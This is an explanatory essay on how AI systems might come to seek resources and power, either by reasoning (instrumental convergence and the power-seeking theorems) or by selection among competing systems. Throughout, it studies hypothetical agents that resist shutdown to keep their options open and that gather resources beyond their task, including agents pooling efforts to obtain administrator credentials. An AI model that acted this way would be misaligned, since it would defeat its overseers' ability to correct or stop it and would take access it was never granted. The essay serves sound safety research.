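# How competition among AI systems can produce resource seeking that no single system intends

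## What does it mean for a population to seek resources when none of its members does?

In writing on AI safety, resource seeking is the tendency of an AI system to gather more money, computing power, energy, data or access than its task needs. The usual explanation is that a system with a goal works out that resources would help and goes after them. Another explanation is that if the systems that gather more also last longer and leave more copies, they will come to make up most of the population, whether or not any of them has worked out that resources would help.

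A made-up example shows how the population explanation works on its own. A hundred trading bots run the same code and earn the same 10% a month on the money in their accounts. They differ only in one setting, which fixes the share of profit a bot reinvests rather than pays out to its owner. Ninety bots reinvest 20% of their profit, and ten reinvest 80%. No bot has any model of the future. Each account starts the year with $1,000, and after twelve months a 20% bot holds about $1,268 and an 80% bot about $2,518. The owners copy each of the ten bots with the highest balances, shut down ten of the others to make room, and reset every account to $1,000. Twenty bots now reinvest 80%. If the owners keep copying all the top bots each year, the number rises to forty after the second year, eighty after the third, and all hundred after the fourth.

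No bot wanted to reinvest, and the owners need not have wanted it either, since they may never have opened the settings file. But the result depended heavily on what the owners measured. Over that first year, each 20% bot paid out about $1,073 and each 80% bot only about $380, so owners who copied the bots with the largest payouts would have moved the same population toward less reinvestment.

### Resource seeking by reasoning

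The explanation that starts inside a single system goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, is a robot built to play chess. It can't play chess when switched off, so by its own standard it should resist being switched off. It should also try to get space, time, matter and free energy, because these would help it play more and better chess, as they would help with almost any other goal. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts on the way.

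In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea and named it instrumental convergence. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an intermediate goal because it helps with something else. Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to seek resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as this doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

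For this to work, the agent must have a goal that reaches some way into the future, recognise that resources would serve it, and act accordingly. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise this. Later researchers turned part of the argument into theorems about what is best for a single agent. Philosophers still dispute the thesis, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine whether it is true.

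Bostrom's clearest case for resource seeking is an agent with no serious rivals. Agents that compete with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and he wrote that strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. The argument that agents will reason their way to seeking resources is therefore strongest for a single agent, whereas selection requires several.

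### Resource seeking by selection

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some variants persist or multiply more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for it in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the last requirement is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring its members have. Offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait, which is how Lewontin himself later put it. In short, the requirements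 are variation, inheritance and differential propagation.

AI systems can vary in more than their weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Two copies of one model are different variants if they run with different prompts, memories, tools or constraints.

Inheritance can be exact, as when a program copies a file without error, or loose, as when a developer trains a new model starting from an old one or reuses a prompt that worked. Lewontin's argument doesn't depend on a particular mechanism, so it would hold for cultural as well as genetic inheritance. Software can also pass on what it acquired while in use, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this inheritance of acquired improvements and its effect on the speed of adaptation.

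Differential propagation means that some variants get more running copies than others, stay in service longer, or become the starting point for more successors. A variant's fitness is the rate at which this happens, no matter who does the copying. A lineage is a chain of systems in which each inherits traits from the one before. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will at first decide which lineages grow, because humans allocate the computing power. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology. For AI, the distinction may matter a good deal, since a person who chooses which systems to copy can choose gentle ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this is already happening, and that AI is being selected for being useful and submissive to its users.

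Counting individuals is harder for software than for animals. All the instances of a lineage may share the same weights and infrastructure, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that one fault can then hit every instance at once. So a thousand running copies may behave more like one individual than a thousand.

Natural selection does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other. Selection could likewise act on the bots if they traded in separate markets and never touched each other's money. Copying does matter. If owners only shut down the poorest bots, the mix of bots would change, but Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as one part of natural selection and insufficient alone.

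In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the three conditions in a set-up similar to the trading bots. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent works under. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it left the market, and an agent with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory. Even so, in a market that charged for every token (a small chunk of text) of output, average output per problem fell from 309 tokens to 160 over 25 rounds.

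### Alchian's firms

Economists faced this question long before trading bots existed. Their textbooks describe firms as maximising profit, but real managers cannot do so because they do not know how their choices will turn out. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed setting motive aside at first to see how much economists could still explain. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travellers will be a day later, even though none of them knew which road had petrol. If the petrol were on another road, the pattern of travel would change even if every traveller made the same choice as before. The travellers who keep going seem to have adapted to their environment, but the environment has selected them, or "adopted"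 them, as Alchian put it.

He then brought the point back to firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his labour force. The firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour even if no firm changes. The businessmen would be telling the truth, but their answers would not reveal the change in the average. Inspecting any one trading bot would fail to reveal a change in the population of bots for the same reason.

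Alchian concluded that economists could keep using the tools they had built for profit maximisers to predict what a population of firms would do, even if no firm maximised anything. He then added imitation and trial and error back into his account, and named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. A firm has only to beat its actual competitors, and selection can act only on what someone has tried, so Alchian did not claim that the survivors are the best possible firms. Nor did he claim that purpose is absent from business. Luck also produces long-lived winners. Alchian estimated that if two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the early winner lost his lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. We can therefore infer little from the age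 and wealth of a firm or bot until we know how many started.

Later economists tried to prove the stronger claim that only profit maximisers or rational investors survive in markets. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys their mixed results, several of which depend on the same setting that separates the bots. In one model of a securities market, a trader who saves at the highest rate and spreads the savings according to the true odds ends up with all the wealth. In other models, where traders cannot insure against every event, over-optimistic traders can push asset prices so high that rational traders choose to spend more and save less, and so die out. In work the survey describes, Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of what they pay their owners. Such a firm caps the earnings it keeps, so a run of losses can bankrupt it. Selection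 therefore favours policies that last longer than the one that serves the owners best.

Omohundro had also described this kind of pressure in his talk. He said that economic competition and biological evolution both push agents towards rational behaviour, because rivals exploit whatever is irrational. These processes, he added, act only on weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now, whereas an AI system examining its own design could look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet.

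### Where selection can act

Alchian's selection works on firms, and the owners' selection works on programs. Something similar can happen inside a single model during training. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, strengthening patterns of computation that lead to good scores and weakening others. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes this as a search over a massive number of policies, some of which might seek influence; patterns that seek to expand their own influence tend to gain more of it unless competition or deliberate effort suppresses them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour patterns that apply in many situations, because it reinforces them more often, while reasoning that is never used may weaken. No pattern is born or dies, so Lewontin's conditions fit only loosely. Selection may also produce a model that does reason about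 resources, which is the kind of agent Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

After training, selection can act on deployed systems. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) separates the "inner loop" of weight updates from an outer loop in which competitors replace models that do worse in use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects evolutionary forces to influence which systems people copy and which fade away, even with humans overseeing development. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) raises the possibility that fierce enough competition could make AI systems converge on a single final goal, whichever one gathers resources best, because systems with any other goal would die. This goes further than instrumental convergence, which allows final goals to remain varied. The paper also gives reasons why there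 might be no single best goal, including that the best goal may depend on the rivals' goals.

Selection can also act on the firms and states that use AI. A company whose systems earn more can buy more computing power and run more of those systems. Their traits then spread as the company gains market share, even if nobody at the company compared two variants.

Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant in the mould *Aspergillus* that selection among particles favours, because it crowds out the normal type inside cells, but that selection among organisms removes, because it kills any organism that carries only the mutant. Similarly, a developer might train resource gathering out of its models and then lose customers to a rival that had not done so. But Lewontin also complained that biologists accepted selection at levels other than the individual with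 almost no direct evidence for it. The logic of selection can apply at any level, but selection may be weak or absent at some of them.

### Crowds that share subgoals

Another group effect is easy to confuse with selection. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a blog post, considers many agents whose goals differ but do not conflict. These agents do best by working together on subgoals that are useful to all of them, and the more varied the agents are, the more general those subgoals have to be. For example, a coding agent, a translation agent and a scheduling agent that share a server have little in common, but all three could use administrator credentials. The post predicts that such a group would prefer credentials, which they can all use at once, to money, which they would have to split. By the post's own estimate, one version of the idea is trivial and another is false, with something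 useful in between.

The crowd effect can occur without copying. A group with fixed membership can still cooperate to get the credentials, whereas the trading bots' reinvestment rate would stop rising once their owners stopped copying and closing accounts. But the crowd effect requires members that can recognise a useful subgoal, which the trading bots cannot do. It is therefore a collective form of instrumental convergence, in which the number and variety of agents partly substitute for the foresight that a single agent would need.

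Two main mechanisms can lead to resource seeking. In instrumental convergence, a system gathers resources because it has a goal and works out that resources would serve it. In selection, resource gatherers come to fill a population because systems that gather more last longer and leave more copies, whatever goes on inside them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers the two separately, discussing instrumentally rational power-seeking under rogue AI and evolutionary pressure under the race to build AI.

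## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about a single agent?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with almost any goal would want to survive and gather resources. Other researchers have since tried to prove something similar mathematically. Their power-seeking theorems show that, under stated assumptions, an agent does best for most goals by keeping more options open. Much of this work builds on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models the agent's world as a Markov decision process.

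### Rewards, policies and POWER

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for 97%. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards, or the highest average total if chance plays a part.

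Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they imagined picking a reward function at random and asked how well an agent could do from a given state. They wrote the measure in capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state the agent is in, and R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution. V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would earn from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. E means the average over all the reward functions in the distribution. The factor at the front turns a total into a reward per step. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ / (1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9, and multiplying by the factor gives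 1.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms, where it must pick one room and stay there. Like every other state in this model, shutdown has a reward, and for some reward functions it is the best state to be in. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

Once the robot has shut down, its reward per step is the random number assigned to shutdown, which is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. In the corridor, the robot can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average, so the corridor has a POWER of 3/4.

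We can also ask how often each action is the right one. A very patient robot, with γ close to 1, cares almost entirely about where it ends up. There are four places to end up, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are down the corridor. Entering the corridor is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. (This would be true for any continuous distribution of rewards, whereas the POWER of 3/4 depends on the rewards being uniform.)

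A less patient robot gives more weight to the corridor's own reward, which on average is no higher than the reward for shutdown. In this example, the probability that the corridor is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 5/8 when γ = 0.5 and 1/2 when the robot cares only about the next step (γ = 0).

### The swapping argument

The general result doesn't require random rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best end state, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room makes the first room the best instead. The same works for the other two rooms, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three rearranged versions that favour the corridor. If the four end states have four different rewards, those rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, of which 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour the corridor.

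Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many members as the alternative is. They proved this for actions whose later options contain a copy of the alternative's, meaning that relabelling the states would fit the smaller set of options inside the larger one. One version of the theorem holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it needs. Another version, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, applies much more widely because it compares only the states, or repeating cycles of states, where the agent could end up.

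An agent of this patient kind will therefore tend not to end up in any particular final state if it could reach others. Designers often represent shutdown as a final state, so the agent will tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions over the game's states make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

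The tendency to keep options open isn't always sinister. A robot would also tend not to settle in any one spot in a room, or to smash a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it fewer options. Turner and colleagues proved results about options and survival. They did not prove that agents gather resources, but conjectured that optimal policies with γ near 1 would do so at other agents' expense.

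"Most" also refers to the number of rearrangements of a reward function, not to how likely each one is to occur. Turner and colleagues pointed out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements far more likely than others. They added that it may still be hard to find the ones that don't reward bad behaviour.

### When more POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

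A row of three rooms, A, B and C, gives the same numbers. The agent can stay in a room or move on to the next one, but it can't go back. At the start it can enter either A or B. Entering A leaves it three rooms to choose from, and the best of the three has an average reward of 3/4. Entering B leaves it two, and the better of the two has an average reward of 2/3. But a patient agent that already knows its rewards should enter A only if A is the best room, which happens a third of the time. If B or C is best, going through A delays its arrival.

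The agent knows its goal, so it gains nothing from options it will never use. POWER can still give those options value because it averages over goals the agent might have had. The theorem about optimal actions applies only if the two actions lead to separate sets of places, as they do at the robot's junction. It doesn't apply here because both routes lead to B and C.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

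Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged. Turner later thought the theorem had a deeper problem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorem gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, but the reward only steers changes to the system's weights. The trained system need not have the reward as its goal, so the optimal policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to the policy that training produces.

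The same note pointed readers to later work that dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure that takes a setting as input and produces a choice. The setting could be a utility function that the agent maximises or a reward function that someone uses to train it. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can always turn a choice of the first into a choice of the second. If there are n ways to do this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then each orbit (all the rearrangements of a given setting) contains at least n times as many settings that lead to the second set of outcomes as settings that lead to the first.

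One example is a Pac-Man who can run into a ghost and die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A Pac-Man who picks the outcome with the highest value dies in two of the six cases and survives in four, and so does one who picks the lowest. The tendency to survive therefore comes from there being more ways to live than to die, together with a choice that depends on the values, rather than from being good at maximising. A Pac-Man who heads for the ghost whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to him.

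The argument for power-seeking needs a system whose choices depend on later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If settings assign values to the moves themselves, those that favour some other move outnumber those that favour the ladder by at least four to one, so the player usually dies. If settings assign values to what happens later, most favour climbing down.

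The argument also requires a capable algorithm. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, was too poor at exploring to leave the game's first room, so no reward for items elsewhere could have made it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away but stays in the first room because the only item there, a key, is worth more. Swapping the two values will make it go for the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with ability.

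The strength of the tendency depends heavily on the form of the reward. If every possible final screen has its own value, the overwhelming majority of settings favour leaving the first room, because vastly more screens lie outside it. If just the key and the sword have values, the swap guarantees only that at least as many settings favour leaving as staying. So if a system's reward depends on a few broad features of the world, the tendency may be much weaker than a count of the world's states would suggest.

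### Goals that fit the training data

Training favours goals that produce good behaviour in training, rather than choosing goals at random, so it might remove the bad ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked how much of the theorem still holds under this selection. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

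Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. They assumed that it can't get back from there to any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of unfamiliar states leaves its training behaviour as good as before, so every rearranged goal is still in the set. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but could visit some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutting down optimal, the shutdown reward must therefore be higher than the reward of any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of such a state lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly, so carrying on becomes better than shutting down.

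If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in the set. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. More states qualify as γ rises, since a patient agent gives more weight to later visits.

The result also assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to give it any goal in the set. The second assumption matters more. It implies that what an agent learned about familiar states gives no guidance about the value of unfamiliar ones. Real networks do generalise from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, though sometimes badly, as in CoinRun. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax both assumptions.

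### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics and disputes its use. In arguments about catastrophic risk, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
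- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The risk argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue things like power even to the point of catastrophe for humanity. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent can find power useful without thinking it is worth the harm.

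Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish this claim. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent with catastrophic aims harder to stop, but it doesn't show that agents will have such aims. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could include saving the whales. Showing that an agent would take control of everything, rather than just keep its options open, requires a further argument. Gallow has suggested that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

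Thorstad also doubts that the number of states can support much of a conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If the robot at the junction had twelve separate dreams to choose from instead of one shutdown state, the best of its fifteen possible end states would be a dream with probability 12/15. By the logic of the theorem, most patient robots would now choose to enter Dreamland. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them as it would value shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states.

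A defender of the theorems could reply that agents care about differences between states of the outside world but not about differences between dreams. That is a plausible assumption, but part of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to need so few assumptions about what agents care about.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The swapped values are mathematically possible, but he was never close to having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. He thinks the same would be true of a capable system with reasonable training data. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that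 it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means. But the objection to counting doesn't depend on that answer, since it applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to pick any goal that fits the data. Answering the objection would require showing which goals training tends to produce, and none of the theorems addresses this.

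### Tarsney's narrower claim

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, thinks something important survives these objections. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he replies to an earlier version of them, which Thorstad set out in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney replaces the Markov decision process, which has rewards at every step, with a tree of choices and chance events that an agent works through until it reaches a final outcome. The agent has a utility for each outcome and maximises its expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney assumes that its utilities are random, that all outcomes are equally likely to get any given utility, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

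At each point in the decision tree, the agent can bring about some range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The wider the range, the more power the agent has. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely to choose the first. Survival is such a position, with a little idealisation, because an agent that survives could always do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died.

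If a position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can improve its prospects whatever it wants, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, even at some risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, since more of them helps with nearly any aim, though he admits the fit is loose. This argument still supports resource seeking more directly than the one from POWER, where resources came in only as a conjecture.

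Most real choices involve a trade-off, and the ranking often fails in those cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. One lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other nine prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which ability gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

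The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would prefer this to nearly any other position, and might give up a lot for it, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required extreme sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful parties, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and trying for it is dangerous.

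The philosophers Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than they first appear to. Tarsney argues that agents whose goals are unknown tend to seek power, but he says explicitly that he has not argued that real AI systems will have such goals. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, but that doesn't show that they wouldn't. Both differ from the risk argument on how much designers will know about and control the goals of the systems they build.

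### POWER with several agents

The theorems cover one agent in a fixed environment, so they leave out rivals. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to games with several players. It defines a player's POWER as the reward the player could get with its best reply to the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

The main result applies to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In chess, for example, the total is 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. When two beginners play, either could win by switching to perfect play, so each has a POWER close to 1 and together they have nearly 2. Their combined POWER falls to 0 only when each is already playing the best reply to the other, which is called a Nash equilibrium. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others can exploit,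 and any further gain in one player's POWER has to come from a loss in another's.

This result concerns complete conflict. Power need not be scarce when all players want the same thing, although the follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* describes only a partial result for that case. In an example from Tarsney, several people are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

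Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, studied the cases in between by simulating a human and an AI on a grid of nine squares. The human first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while alone on the grid. The AI then learned its own best policy against the human's fixed one. When the two always had identical rewards, the human had more POWER if the AI stood in the centre, where the AI had the most moves available. When their rewards were independent, the AI's freedom of movement in the centre reduced the human's POWER, even though neither agent's goal opposed the other's.

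These extensions add competition but still describe what individual agents have reason to do. The set of players is fixed, and a player that does badly gets a low reward without disappearing or leaving fewer copies. One of the trading bots with a fixed reinvestment rate would have some POWER under these definitions, because POWER measures what the best policy could achieve from the bot's position. But nothing in the models would make the bot seek more POWER, or make bots with more POWER multiply.

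## How does selection spread resource gathering without anyone reasoning about it?

Selection takes much less mathematics than the power-seeking theorems, because goals don't come into it. All it needs is growth rates. Suppose a population of AI systems contains two variants that do the same work. Systems of one variant, the gatherers, also pick up resources that their tasks don't call for, and the plain systems don't. Write G for the number of gatherers and N for the number of plain systems, and let each number grow in proportion to itself:

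dG/dt = a × G

dN/dt = b × N

The growth rates a and b are the number of new copies that people or programs make, minus the number of closures, per system per unit of time. The gatherers' growth advantage, s, is a − b.

The make-up of the population depends on the gatherers' share, p = G / (G + N). The population as a whole grows at the mean rate m = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and the gatherers' share rises if they grow faster than that:

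dp/dt = (a − m) × p = s × p × (1 − p)

This is the replicator equation for two variants. Baez derives it for any number of variants in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021), and lets each variant's growth rate depend on the numbers of all the others.

If s stays constant, the equation is easy to solve by following the odds, p / (1 − p), which are just the ratio of gatherers to plain systems. G grows as e^(at) and N as e^(bt), so the ratio grows as e^(st). Taking logarithms, with p₀ as the starting share, gives

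ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s × t

The log-odds of the faster variant therefore rise by s per unit of time. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same formula and the growth rates of two cancer cell lines to predict how they would fare against each other. The formula works for both cells and software because it doesn't depend on what either is trying to do.

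### From one in a million to half

When gatherers are half the population, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. A variant that starts as one system in a million has log-odds of about −13.8. If s is 0.05 per generation, the variant needs 13.8 / 0.05, or about 276 generations, to reach half the population, compared with about 28 if s is 0.5.

| Starting share of gatherers | Generations to reach half, s = 0.05 | Generations to reach half, s = 0.5 |
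|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 138 | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 276 | 28 |
| 1 in a billion | 414 | 41 |

A purge that cuts the gatherers from one in a thousand to one in a million delays their spread by only 138 generations at the lower advantage and 14 at the higher one, because the formula uses the logarithm of their starting share. To stop them for good, someone would have to reduce s to zero or below, or remove every copy and keep new ones from appearing.

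Gatherers remain rare for most of this period. At s = 0.05, they take 184 of the 276 generations to reach 1% of systems, then another 92 to reach 50%. An inspector who examined 100 randomly chosen systems in generation 150 would have an 83% chance of finding no gatherers.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If a generation is a yearly model release, 276 generations take 276 years, but if it is an hourly round of copying, they take less than twelve days. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations determines how far selection goes, and that several generations of AI systems could fit into a few minutes. His argument holds only if the advantage per generation stays the same as generations get shorter. Chevin (2010) explains in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* that the advantage per generation is the advantage per unit of time multiplied by the length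 of a generation. If gatherers outgrow plain systems by 5% a year, replacing every system hourly won't make their share rise any faster over the year.

Chevin's main complaint was that many biologists divide one growth rate by the other when they should subtract. A variant's share rises equally fast whether it grows at 2% a day against a rival's 1% or at 51% against 50%, because the difference is one percentage point in both cases. Dividing the rates would wrongly suggest that the variant has a much larger advantage in the first case.

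The smooth formula is also inaccurate when there are very few copies. An owner might shut down a lone gatherer for some unrelated reason before it leaves any successors. Biologists estimate a lone newcomer's chance of taking over with a rule of thumb from J. B. S. Haldane, which *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* extends to a wider class of populations. In the simplest case, a single copy with a small advantage s takes over a large population of constant size with probability of about 2s, or 10% when s = 0.05. By the calculation in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, about 37% of slightly favoured newcomers usually disappear in the first generation.

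A variation found in one in a million systems will probably vanish if that means one copy among a million, but it is practically certain to take hold if it means a thousand copies among a billion. Even a variation that starts as a single copy may get further chances. If it keeps arising independently, with a 10% chance of taking hold each time, there is a 90% chance that it has taken hold by its twenty-second appearance.

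### What the argument needs

In the replicator equation, the variants themselves never change. Real systems differ by degrees, and people edit them between versions. Around 1970, the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that covers such cases too. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a form equivalent to this one:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a system, such as the share of profit that a trading bot reinvests. The fitness w is the number of successors a system leaves in one round, and a system that stays in service counts as its own successor. W and Z are the averages of w and z over the population, and ΔZ is the change in Z from one round to the next. Δz is the average z of a system's successors minus the system's own z, and E is the average over all systems. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems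 with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

Of the hundred trading bots, ninety reinvest 20% and ten reinvest 80%, for an average of 26%. The owners copy each 80% bot once and close ten of the 20% bots, so an 80% bot leaves two successors and a 20% bot leaves 8/9 of one on average. The covariance between number of successors and reinvestment rate is 6 percentage points. Because the copies are exact, E(w × Δz) is zero, and the average reinvestment rate rises by 6 points to 32%.

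If a cautious technician lowers every bot's rate by 6 points during the year, the 80% bots still leave more than twice as many successors as the others, and each successor still closely resembles its parent. But E(w × Δz) is now −6, which cancels the increase from selection, so the average stays at 26%.

Selection spreads resource gathering only if systems differ in how much they gather, those that gather more tend to leave more copies or stay in service longer, and their successors inherit enough of the habit that editing and retraining don't cancel the gain. Hendrycks considers inheritance the easy condition to meet, since each version of an AI system needs only some similarity to the one before. That is enough for selection to act, but whether gathering increases depends on how the gain from selection compares with the loss from editing and retraining, as the technician's bots show.

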